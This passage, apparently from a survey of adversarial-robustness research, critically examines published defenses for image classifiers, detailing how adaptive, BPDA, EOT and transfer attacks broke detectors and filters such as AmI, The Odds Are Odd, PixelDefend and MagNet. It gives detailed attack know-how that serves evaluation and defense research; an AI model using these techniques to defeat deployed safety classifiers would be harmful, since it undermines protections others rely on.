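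### How large a change counts as a break?

Most of these results are average distances, not success rates under a limit on distance. The attack has no such limit and can enlarge the change until it works, so one would expect a 100% success rate against any network. The detector's effect shows only in the distance. Whether a distance of 2.26 counts as a break depends on how much change the threat model allows, which the detector papers often did not state. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the distance with that for the undefended network and considered whether a person would notice the change.

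The choice hardly matters for Grosse and colleagues' detector, since it would make a real difference only under a limit close to the narrow gap between 2.05 and 2.26. It matters much more for the kernel density detector. Carlini and Wagner say people begin to notice the change at that detector's distance of 3.81, so under a limit of 3 it might have stopped most attacks on digits.

Tramèr later listed some of the missing limits. He gives an L2 distance of 2.7 for the CIFAR-10 results of Feinman and colleagues, and the attack on their dropout detector needed only 1.1 on average. He gives an L∞ distance of 0.5 for Grosse and colleagues, but one cannot tell from an average L2 distance how many of the attack images stayed within that limit.

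The threshold matters most when the attacker lacks the detector's weights. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half and trained one defended network on each half. They attacked the first network with full knowledge of it, then tried the resulting images on the second. Against Grosse and colleagues' detector, 98% of the images succeeded, at a mean distance of 5.3 from the originals. Without a detector, the success rate was also 98%, at a mean distance of 5.1.

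Carlini and Wagner conclude that the detector is also ineffective against this attacker, which is right when the comparison is with having no detector. But the distance of 5.3 is far above 3.81, the point at which people begin to notice changes to digits. Someone who claimed only that this attacker cannot succeed with invisible changes could say that the experiment does not refute the claim. Most of the protection would come from the secrecy of the weights, which raised the distance from 2.05 to 5.1, while the detector added only 0.2.

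The other detectors varied in how much they hindered a less informed attacker. An attacker with a separate 5% of the training images did as well against the kernel density detector as one with full knowledge. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the adversarial digit images transferred, and 98% did when the mean distance rose to 4.23.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality: was it a defense?

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how an image's neighbors are spread out around it. Take the $k$ nearest ordinary images, with distances $r_1$ to $r_k$ computed from the activations in one layer of the classifier:

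$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

If the neighbors evenly fill a surface of $m$ dimensions, the number within distance $r$ grows like $r^m$ and the formula gives roughly $m$. Adversarial images tend to lie just off the surface that ordinary pictures occupy, so Ma and colleagues expected them to have higher values, and found that they did for five attacks. They then trained a simple classifier on the values from all layers, and it generally did better than earlier detectors.

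Athalye and colleagues included Ma and colleagues' work in their 2018 study, although Ma and colleagues had told them that it was not intended as a defense. Athalye and colleagues justified this by pointing out that Ma and colleagues had tried their own adaptive attack, reported that it never succeeded, and so presented the detector as hard to evade. According to Athalye and colleagues, that attack failed because it followed the gradient of the distances to the current nearest neighbors. A successful image usually has different neighbors, so the search went in the wrong direction.

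Instead of building a better adaptive attack, they ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial images for the classifier alone, with an L∞ budget of 0.015, half the usual one. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of these images as ordinary, almost the same as the 98% of unmodified images it accepted.

Ma and colleagues' paper describes its main goal as characterizing adversarial images, "instead of being applied as a pure defense method", and leaves robust detection under variations such as attack confidence to future work. (Athalye and colleagues cite private correspondence for that goal, not the paper, so Ma and colleagues may have added the sentence later.) The paper claims robustness only to the low-confidence version of the attack. High-confidence images do not contradict that claim, so it is misleading to count this case among defenses broken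 "in the original threat model". The attack does refute the suggestion that an adaptive attacker would find the detector hard to evade, because an attacker evaded it without trying to adapt.

A separate group, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), reached a result similar to Athalye's in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They varied the confidence of oblivious attacks and also transferred adversarial images from other networks. They concluded that local intrinsic dimensionality has limited power to characterize adversarial images and is ineffective for the transferred ones.

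### AmI: an attack that ignored the detector

AmI, short for "Attacks meet Interpretability", is a detector of adversarial images for face recognition that Tao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2018. It identifies neurons that matter for facial features, makes a copy of the network that gives those neurons more weight, and rejects any image that the two networks classify differently.

Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* concludes that AmI is not robust. He picked a wrong label at random, made a high-confidence adversarial image for the original network alone, and checked whether the defended system accepted it. If it didn't, he tried again with another label. He eventually succeeded on every image, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate was therefore 0%, lower than the 9.9% rate at which it rejects ordinary images.

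Carlini calls this attack oblivious to the defense. He did make each image without regard to the defense, but he needed the defended system to find out which images it would accept. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 3% per attempt. Someone who did not know about AmI and sent a single image would usually have failed. This makes no difference against a white-box claim, because an attacker with the published code can make all 25 attempts in private.

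It is hard to say whether AmI claimed to withstand an attacker who is aware of it, because according to Carlini, the paper contains no threat model and no specific claim about robustness. The only response he reports from the AmI team is that they had meant the L∞ bound to be 0.01, about a third of the usual one. The paper never states this bound, but Carlini kept to it. His conclusion covers only untargeted attacks, which succeed if a face is recognized as any wrong person, so it does not cover an attacker who wants to pass as a particular person.

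### The Odds Are Odd: an aware attack of the wrong kind

The third case is the clearest, because *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) states that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

Their detector adds random noise η to the image many times and watches how the scores move. If the classifier predicts label $y$, the detector computes for every other label $j$

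$$g_{y,j}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[Z(x+\eta)_j - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_j - Z(x)_y\big]$$

This is how far noise shifts the balance from $y$ toward $j$. For an ordinary image, the shift is usually small. An adversarial image sits in a narrow region surrounded by its true class, so noise tends to push it back into that class. The detector compares each shift with its usual mean and spread and rejects the image if any shift is unusually large. Against standard PGD on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, it detected 99% of adversarial images with a false positive rate under 1%.

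Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies to find images that stay misclassified under noise. Detection fell to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%. The detector missed 28.6% of the images and the classifier alone got only 2.8% right, so at least a quarter of the images fooled both. These figures already contradict the claim that an aware adversary cannot evade the detector, although Roth and colleagues described the remaining protection as remarkably high.

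Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, argue that this was the wrong attack. An image can stay misclassified under noise while its scores still shift in a suspicious way, and the detector measures the shift. They therefore made adversarial images whose scores imitate those of ordinary pictures. For each target label $t$, they computed the average scores $h_t$ of ordinary pictures that the classifier labels $t$, and the average scores $h'_t$ of noisy copies of those pictures. Their attack then minimizes

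$$\alpha\,\big\|Z(x') - h_t\big\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|Z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\big\|_2$$

With the same perturbation budget of 8/255, the detector flagged at most 2.2% of these images, a lower rate than the 5% of ordinary images it rejects at the same threshold. Hosseini and colleagues used a different network from Roth and colleagues, so they did not recompute the 71.4% figure, but their attack stays within the stated threat model and refutes the general claim.

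They then trained new detectors on the scores of their own attack images. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, one detector caught 83% of the imitations but only 2.9% of images made specifically to evade it. They conclude that such scores cannot be used to detect adversarial images at all. Their evidence comes from one dataset and a small detector network, which is too little to support that conclusion, but their attack breaks the published test whether or not the conclusion holds.

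Roth and colleagues tested their detector with the care usual in the field. They tried several attacks that took the detector into account, including one that computed gradients through the statistical test, and reported the one that worked best. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the same problem in thirteen defenses, whose creators had all tried adaptive attacks that proved too weak.

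### A badly weighted attack in 2026

A recent defense for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text descriptions, shows how much one setting of an adaptive attack can matter. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edit one layer of the model so that adversarial images produce a strong response $p(x)$ in a chosen direction. When $p(x)$ reaches a threshold τ, the system doesn't reject the image but adds a small correction to it before classifying it. An attacker who knows about the detector still wants to keep $p(x)$ below τ to avoid this correction.

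The threat model in the paper states the budget but not what the attacker knows about the probe. The headline result, an average robust accuracy of 52.3% over 16 datasets, comes from attacks that make no attempt to avoid the probe. For a test on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues had the attacker maximize

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big) - \beta \cdot \max\big(p(x') - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

CE is the usual classification loss and β is the weight on evading the probe. With a budget of 1/255 and ten steps, they found:

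| Weight β on evading the probe | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with the defense | 39.6% | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.7% |
| Robust accuracy without the defense | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that at β = 1, the attacker spends so much effort on the probe that it changes the label less often, even on the undefended model. If they had tested only β = 1, they would have reported 34.7% as the accuracy under an adaptive attack and missed a further drop of 7.5 points. Carlini and Wagner's scaling of $G$ was meant to avoid this problem.

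The 27.2% is only an upper bound. Wang and colleagues tried four weights, the nonzero ones a factor of ten apart, and the best weight may lie between those they tried. Running more steps, or scoring each image against whichever of the four attacks works best on it, could also lower the figure. The defended model is still far more accurate under this attack than the undefended one, but it is unclear from these numbers how much of that gap a better attack would close.

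### If detection worked, classification would too

All of these breaks required building an attack, but Tramèr offers a way to judge a detector's claim without one. He proves that a detector robust within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust within ε/2.

The construction is short. Suppose an attacker has moved an image from $x$ to $x'$, a distance of at most ε/2. Run the detector on $x'$, and if it gives a label, use that label. If it rejects $x'$, search everything within ε/2 of $x'$ for an image that it accepts, and use the label of that one. The search cannot come up empty, because the original $x$ is within reach and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$, and within that distance a robust detector never accepts an image with a wrong label. The answer is therefore correct. (Error-correcting codes work in a similar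 way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.)

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results would imply a classifier more robust than any that existed. For example, Miller and colleagues reported results for a CIFAR-10 detector that amount to 75% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 distance of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Tramèr thinks such a detector is much more likely to be weak than to be a breakthrough its authors didn't notice.

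The argument requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as L0, L2 and L∞ do but the usual measure of an adversarial patch does not. The classifier also needs unlimited computation for its search, so nobody could run it in practice. The theorem therefore doesn't prove any detector wrong. The suspicion also assumes that extra computation at test time would not by itself make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr's main evidence for this is that robust classifiers seem to lack training data rather than computing power, but he says the question is open. The comparison must also use the best classifiers currently available, which have improved since 2021.

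The Odds Are Odd is one of the two detectors that Tramèr did not flag, though Hosseini and colleagues had already broken it. He lists its robust accuracy as 66% at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255. His method adds the false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors, then subtracts the total from 100%. The 66% matches Roth and colleagues' results for one of their smaller networks against an attacker aware of the detector, where the errors total 33.5% (2.8% + 24.5% + 6.2%). The same calculation for their headline result gives about 95%, which would have looked suspicious. The check is only as reliable as the numbers used in it, and a detector that passes may still be weak.

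Tramèr also treats results against a fixed set of attacks as claims about the worst case. This seems fair for most of the papers, since they present their detectors as defenses. It is less fair to Ma and colleagues, whose figures on digits he also flags (99% at an L2 distance of 4.2, against 72% for the best classifier at half that distance). His argument is a good reason not to use local intrinsic dimensionality as a defense, but their paper had said that defense was not its main goal.

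The few detectors with mathematically proven robustness do survive an attacker who knows everything about them. Tramèr cites one by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a proven robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best comparable classifier had a proven 39% at 4/255, so the option to reject inputs gave similar accuracy at twice the distance, almost exactly as the theorem predicts.

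## Is it fair to approximate the gradient of a defense that has none?

Image quilting and Pixel Deflection both contain steps with no usable gradient, and attackers got past both defenses by computing the gradient of a different function. A white-box attacker is allowed to know every detail of a defense, but it is less clear that the attacker may also use a function that was never part of it.

### How a gradient becomes useless

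Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design makes unavoidable. They trace it to three sources:

- Non-differentiable steps. The output of rounding or JPEG compression moves in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, and at a jump it doesn't exist. Numerical trouble, such as division by a number close to zero, can also spoil a gradient.
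- Randomness. A gradient computed for one random choice describes a model that the defense probably won't use on its next run.
- Very deep computation. Some defenses run a long optimization loop on the image before classifying it. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per step, so over 100 steps a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000.

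One sign of gradient masking is an attack that fails even with a huge budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballots, reports a case in which an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255 left accuracy at 16%, when the correct figure is 0%. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single procedure yet handles masking in deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems alike.

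### Substitute gradients

For a filter $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of the filter's outputs with respect to its inputs. If $g$ rounds, $J_g$ is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But most filters are supposed to leave ordinary pictures looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the derivative of $x$ with respect to itself is the identity matrix. Putting that in place of $J_g$ gives

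$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and applies the resulting step to the original image. This is the straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2013.

BPDA applies to any layer $f^i$ without a useful gradient. The attacker finds a smooth function $h$, not necessarily the identity, with $h(x) \approx f^i(x)$, then runs the real $f^i$ on the forward pass and uses $h$ only to compute the gradient on the backward pass. Because this gradient is slightly wrong, the search usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also tried using $h$ in both passes, but this was many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another.

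Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defense applies a transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker follows the average gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

The attacker draws their own samples $t_1, \dots, t_k$, which requires knowing the distribution $T$ but not the sample the defense will draw when it receives the image. Attackers combine EOT with BPDA against a filter that is both random and non-differentiable.

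Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variable for long optimization loops. The attacker looks for a smooth function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and then searches over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, which doesn't involve the loop.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to one decimal, so the two-pixel image (0.62, 0.48) becomes (0.6, 0.5). The classifier answers A if the first pixel minus the second is positive and B if it is negative, so here it answers A. Rounding removes a tiny change to either original pixel, so the true gradient is zero and an attacker who follows it never changes the image.

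If we treat the rounding as the identity, the gradient of "first minus second" is (1, −1). A step of 0.1 against that direction gives (0.52, 0.58). The real model rounds this to (0.5, 0.6) and outputs B.

The rounding only hid the direction in which to move the pixels and didn't make this image harder to attack. With or without rounding, the answer changes once both pixels move by more than 0.07.

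The attacker has to check the result with the rounding in place. The image (0.56, 0.57) would fool the classifier without the rounding, but the defense rounds it to (0.6, 0.6), which is a tie.

### Is it still an attack on the defense?

A defender could object that BPDA takes the gradient of a model other than the deployed one, $f(g(x))$. The other model contains a function $h$ that the defender never wrote, trained or ran. The deployed model's gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a white-box attacker who computes it correctly will find that. If the attacker may pick any $h$, the term "gradient attack" becomes meaningless, because for every adversarial image there is some $h$ whose gradient points toward it. The defender claimed that the model resists gradient attacks, and by this argument nobody has carried one out.

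The objection is correct that the BPDA gradient is not the gradient of the defense, and BPDA would not refute a claim of robustness only against attackers who follow the exact gradient. But that claim is also true of the two-pixel model, which is not robust in any useful sense.

The usual claim covers every image within the budget, so the attacker may use any method to find an image but must test it on the deployed model. That model, rounding included, misclassifies (0.52, 0.58). Freedom to choose $h$ gives the attacker no unfair advantage, since a badly chosen $h$ leads to images that the deployed model still labels correctly.

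In practice, defenders have seldom called the approximation unfair. More often they have argued that it would not work.

### What a failed approximation shows

If an attack using an approximate gradient fails, the defender can't tell from that failure alone whether no adversarial images exist or the approximation pointed in the wrong direction.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured how much difference this can make. They studied BaRT, a defense by Edward Raff and colleagues that applies a random series of transformations to each image. Raff's team had tested it with BPDA, training a small network to imitate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense, because Raff's team could not release its code or weights, and attacked it with several gradients. The images came from a ten-class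 subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255:

| Gradient the attacker used | Accuracy, nearly all transformations | Accuracy, differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where it exists, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The identity function is the crudest stand-in, yet it worked better than the trained imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel in the imitation networks depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels across a picture 224 pixels wide. An error in one imitation could also ruin the gradient for the whole series. Anyone who ran only the attack with trained imitations would have judged the defense more than twice as robust as it was.

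Under the best attack, the non-differentiable transformations did not improve the defense's robustness and only made it harder to measure. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore advise builders of such defenses to use only differentiable transformations.

Exact gradients don't guarantee a good attack either. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their own defense, which used only differentiable transformations, and it kept 70.8% accuracy against a standard EOT attack. Changing the attack's loss and optimizer reduced that to 6.3%.

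### Four defenses from 2018

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Four of the cases mainly concern gradients.

Thermometer encoding, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer, to stop the network from behaving almost linearly. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PGD cannot run on such inputs directly, so the team designed its own attack and trained the network on the images it produced. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but their own results included a warning sign, since images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%.

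For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each of the $l$ levels with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big)$$

Rounding the ramp up recovers the encoding. (Their paper says to round down, which would turn almost every entry into zero.) BPDA reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They attribute this to training the network only against its designers' weaker attack. Without adversarial training, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy under the designers' attack and 0% under BPDA.

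Stochastic activation pruning, a defense by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off neurons in every layer. Dhillon's team had tested it only with single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that made gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031.

When a defense is random, an attacker might count an attack as successful because the network misclassified the image on a single draw. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test has to use the defense's average answer, with enough draws to estimate it well. Athalye and colleagues did not compute that average, but they ran a stricter version of their own test, in which an attack counted only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%.

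*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) attacked several defenses with EOT and BPDA on 100 ImageNet pictures. The attacks succeeded, but they needed larger changes to the images against the randomized defenses than against the deterministic ones. A randomized defense might therefore keep some of its accuracy when the threat model allows only small changes.

PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to replace the input with a more probable image nearby, through a very long computation. The team claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would require too much computation. BPDA avoids backpropagating through the long computation, and Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 9%.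 They attacked a close copy of PixelDefend, with a newer version of the generative model that was available pretrained.

Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, resisted attack better. It replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network $G$ can produce. Athalye and colleagues first found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, $x' = G(z)$. A perfect search for the closest output would leave such an image unchanged, so they conclude that the principle behind the defense gives 0% accuracy. The real defense searches by gradient descent and doesn't quite return the same image, so the classifier often still labels it correctly. Using BPDA, they succeeded on 45% of the images, leaving 55% accuracy.

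The defender's objection is strong here, because the 0% was measured on an idealized model that nobody deployed, and the 55% on the actual defense. Athalye and colleagues report both and rightly describe the break as partial. The 55% is still only an upper bound on the defense's robustness, and it partly results from an imperfect search that Samangouei and colleagues did not intend as protection.

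### Defenses designed to resist BPDA

Once BPDA was public, defenders began to test against it, and some designed filters that would make it fail.

ME-Net, by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, drops random pixels and reconstructs the image as a simpler matrix. The team tested it with PGD, using the identity function to approximate the gradient of the whole procedure. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke ME-Net and twelve other defenses, noticed that dropping pixels is differentiable, so an attacker need approximate only the reconstruction. The original attack also did not average over the random choices.

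In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) designed a defense to resist BPDA. They wrote that BPDA depends on $g(x) \approx x$, so they built random, non-differentiable filters whose output differs substantially from the input. They report that attacks succeed less than 7% of the time, even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA with EOT.

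But only the straight-through version needs $g(x) \approx x$. Both of Qiu and colleagues' filters compress the image. One then randomly rescales and pads it, and the other moves its pixels around. Once the random choices are fixed, rescaling an image or moving its pixels has an exact gradient, so only the compression has to be approximated. Sitawarin's results suggest that approximating only that step could matter a great deal. The 7% is also for attacks that aim at one chosen wrong label. Qiu and colleagues assume that their filters would stop attacks that accept any wrong label "in the same way", but such attacks are easier.

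*One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (Xiao and Zheng, 2019) proposed a stranger defense, a filter that is itself an adversarial attack. Before classification, the filter runs 13 steps of PGD on the image against a second, smaller network, with a budget of 0.2, over six times the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, the defense kept 80.2% accuracy under the strongest of several BPDA attacks, compared with 82.9% on clean images.

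They tested more carefully than most, trying smooth replacements for the non-differentiable operations, the identity, a trained imitation, finite differences, and expectation over transformation (EOT) with up to 500 samples. The identity attack grew weaker as they chose second networks that changed the image more, and they took this as evidence of growing robustness. But the attack would equally be expected to weaken if the defense were no more robust and the identity had become a worse approximation of it.

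The most damaging attack was a transfer attack, which left the defense with 78.1% accuracy. The same attack left a network trained by Mądry's method with 77.5%, but white-box PGD reduced that network to 42.7%. A defense can therefore score 78% under transfer and be much less robust to white-box attacks. Nobody seems to have published a re-test, so 78.1% remains an upper bound on the defense's accuracy under attack, and it is unclear how close that bound is to the true figure.

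Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, put an optical device inside the network that multiplies its input by a large random matrix unknown even to the defenders. Their BPDA attack, which had to guess another random matrix, did no better than bypassing the device. The attacker lacked the matrix as well as a gradient, so their term "white-box" doesn't really fit. The defenders also had to send a substitute gradient around the device to train the network. A query-only attack, which needs no gradient from inside the network, still succeeded on 70% of the CIFAR-10 images when they ran it on a simulated device.

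Sometimes the gradient exists but takes a lot of computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that researchers still use the identity approximation for this reason against defenses that clean images with a diffusion model.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) reported unusually high robustness without adversarial training. Their defense makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds noise and small random shifts, and gives the network all the copies at once. It also attaches a simple classifier to each of the network's inner layers. They had found that when an attack makes the final layer label a picture of a dog as "car", the classifiers on earlier layers mostly still label it as "dog".

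A rule called CrossMax combines the answers. With $Z_{i,c}$ as the score that layer $i$ gives class $c$, it computes

$$Z'_{i,c} = Z_{i,c} - \max_{c'} Z_{i,c'}, \qquad Z''_{i,c} = Z'_{i,c} - \max_{i'} Z'_{i',c}$$

and then scores each class by its third-highest $Z''$ across the layers. The subtractions stop a single layer or class from dominating, and taking the third-highest value removes outliers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that the layer supplying this value changes as the attacker pushes on it, which forces the attacker into a chase. That is a reason to expect gradient descent to struggle, but it does not show that adversarial images are rare.

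They reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, at 8/255. The best models on RobustBench had 73.7% and 42.7%. They used AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard attack suite, in its version for randomized defenses. After testing variants of CrossMax, they wrote that it was "very likely not accidentally masking gradients". They also observed that attacks on the model produce pictures people can recognize as the target class, and proposed that models with this property will be robust.

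In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan trained ten networks and combined them with CrossMax. The combination kept 78% accuracy under PGD. Jordan then ran PGD on a standard ensemble of the same ten networks and gave the resulting images to the CrossMax version, which classified only 2% correctly. CrossMax had therefore added no robustness against the transferred images. This was not the full defense, however, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own stronger attack had already reduced a similar ensemble to about 17% accuracy.

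Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, first tested the original evaluation by modifying the model so that every image had an adversarial image nearby. The original attack code found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the claim. They then attacked the full defense, which they had trained with the official code. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

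Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, searched for adversarial images on that model, and tested them on the real defense. This alone lowered accuracy to 32.6% and 22.2%. Averaging over the randomness, taking a few further steps on the real defense, and restarting repeatedly lowered it to 4% and 1%. They credit Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein with a similar attack, which appeared at about the same time in a public comment on the defense.

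The 4% and 1% accuracies were wrong. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that at every restart the attack measured the 8/255 budget from the previous round's image instead of the original. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. Fort found the error in December 2024. Jie Zhang agreed, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, wrote publicly: "This was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that." In the corrected version, accuracy falls to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

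In the note, Fort objects to the budget but not to searching on a model without CrossMax. Fort also ran a properly bounded attack on a stronger version of the defense that used all 54 layers of the network, and measured a preliminary accuracy of "> 20%" on CIFAR-100. Fort calls this non-trivial robustness, and it is better than 14%. But if the true figure is near 20%, it is less than half of the 48% in the original paper and far below the 42.7% of the best rival. Fort's measurement therefore supports the critics' main finding that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the defense's robustness.

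Fort also argues that some of the remaining failures should not count. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of classes. People mostly called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. If a change of 8/255 can alter what a person sees, a model that changes its answer has arguably made no mistake. Two selected images and a short list of options are weak evidence, though, and the note does not report how often people change their answer. The original claim was also about L∞ changes of 8/255, with no exception for images that confuse people, so those images count against it.

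## Does a white-box break count against a defense that claimed only black-box robustness?

The gradient attacks in the previous section assume that the attacker has the defended model's weights. Some defenders claim only that their model resists attackers who lack the weights, and a white-box break doesn't by itself refute that claim.

Two formulas make the difference between the two attackers precise. Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so training it twice gives two different networks. Write $r$ for those choices and $h_r$ for the resulting model. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the best possible success rates are

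$$\text{with the weights: } \Pr_r\big[\,\exists\, x' : h_r(x') \ne y\,\big] \qquad\quad \text{without weights or queries: } \max_{x'} \Pr_r\big[\,h_r(x') \ne y\,\big]$$

where $x'$ stays within the perturbation budget. An attacker with the weights can pick a different image for each $r$. An attacker without them has to settle on one image before knowing $r$. If a defender trains eight networks and uses one at random, and each has adversarial images that fool it alone, the white-box attacker always succeeds and the other succeeds one time in eight.

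A critic who wants a white-box break to count against a black-box claim therefore has to add an argument, and there are three in common use:

- **Transfer.** The critic argues that images computed on one copy of the defense also fool other copies. This needs a success rate on a separately trained copy whose weights played no part in the attack.
- **Substitute.** The critic argues that an attacker can train a stand-in for the secret model. This needs the same success rate, and also a reason to think that the attacker in the claim could get the training data, computing power and queries involved.
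- **Gradient masking.** The critic argues that the defense only spoils its own gradients, so an attacker who takes gradients from elsewhere will get past it. This needs an attack that does so and succeeds. A white-box collapse is not enough, since a model can have perfectly good gradients and still lose to an attacker who follows them.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) built the defense *MagNet* from autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. They trained the autoencoders only on ordinary images, so that the networks would copy ordinary images well and adversarial ones badly. MagNet rejects an image if the copy differs too much from it. Otherwise, it passes the copy to the classifier instead of the original.

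In Meng and Chen's threat model for MagNet, the attacker always knows the classifier, including its weights. A gray-box attacker also knows everything about MagNet's autoencoders, including their structure and training set, except their weights. A white-box attacker knows those weights too. In the black-box tests, the attacker was unaware of MagNet and attacked the classifier alone. Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet works against black-box and gray-box attackers. They conceded the white-box case, reporting that an attack on their autoencoder succeeded every time.

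MagNet used randomness to defend against the gray-box attacker, and the paper compared this randomness to a cipher's secret key. For CIFAR-10, MagNet had eight autoencoders, trained with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random at test time. Accuracy on adversarial images computed on one autoencoder was about 0% when MagNet used that autoencoder and above 90% when it used another. With a random pick, accuracy was about 81%.

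That figure is close to what simple arithmetic gives, since seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The attacker in this test prepared an image to fool one autoencoder and hoped the defender would pick that one. Meng and Chen knew an attacker could instead look for an image that fools all eight, but they assumed this would be hard and didn't report trying it. They had also removed the part of MagNet that rejects images, because the attack they used could handle only one network.

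Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing test. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for the image that minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 \;+\; c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) \;+\; d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is an autoencoder that cleans the image, $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves toward the attacker's chosen wrong label, and $D_j$ is a detector that rejects the image when its output exceeds $\tau_j$. The attackers set their own detectors to reject 1% of ordinary images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, to leave a margin for differences between their detectors and the defender's. The attack applies the idea of averaging over a defense's random choices to the randomness of training.

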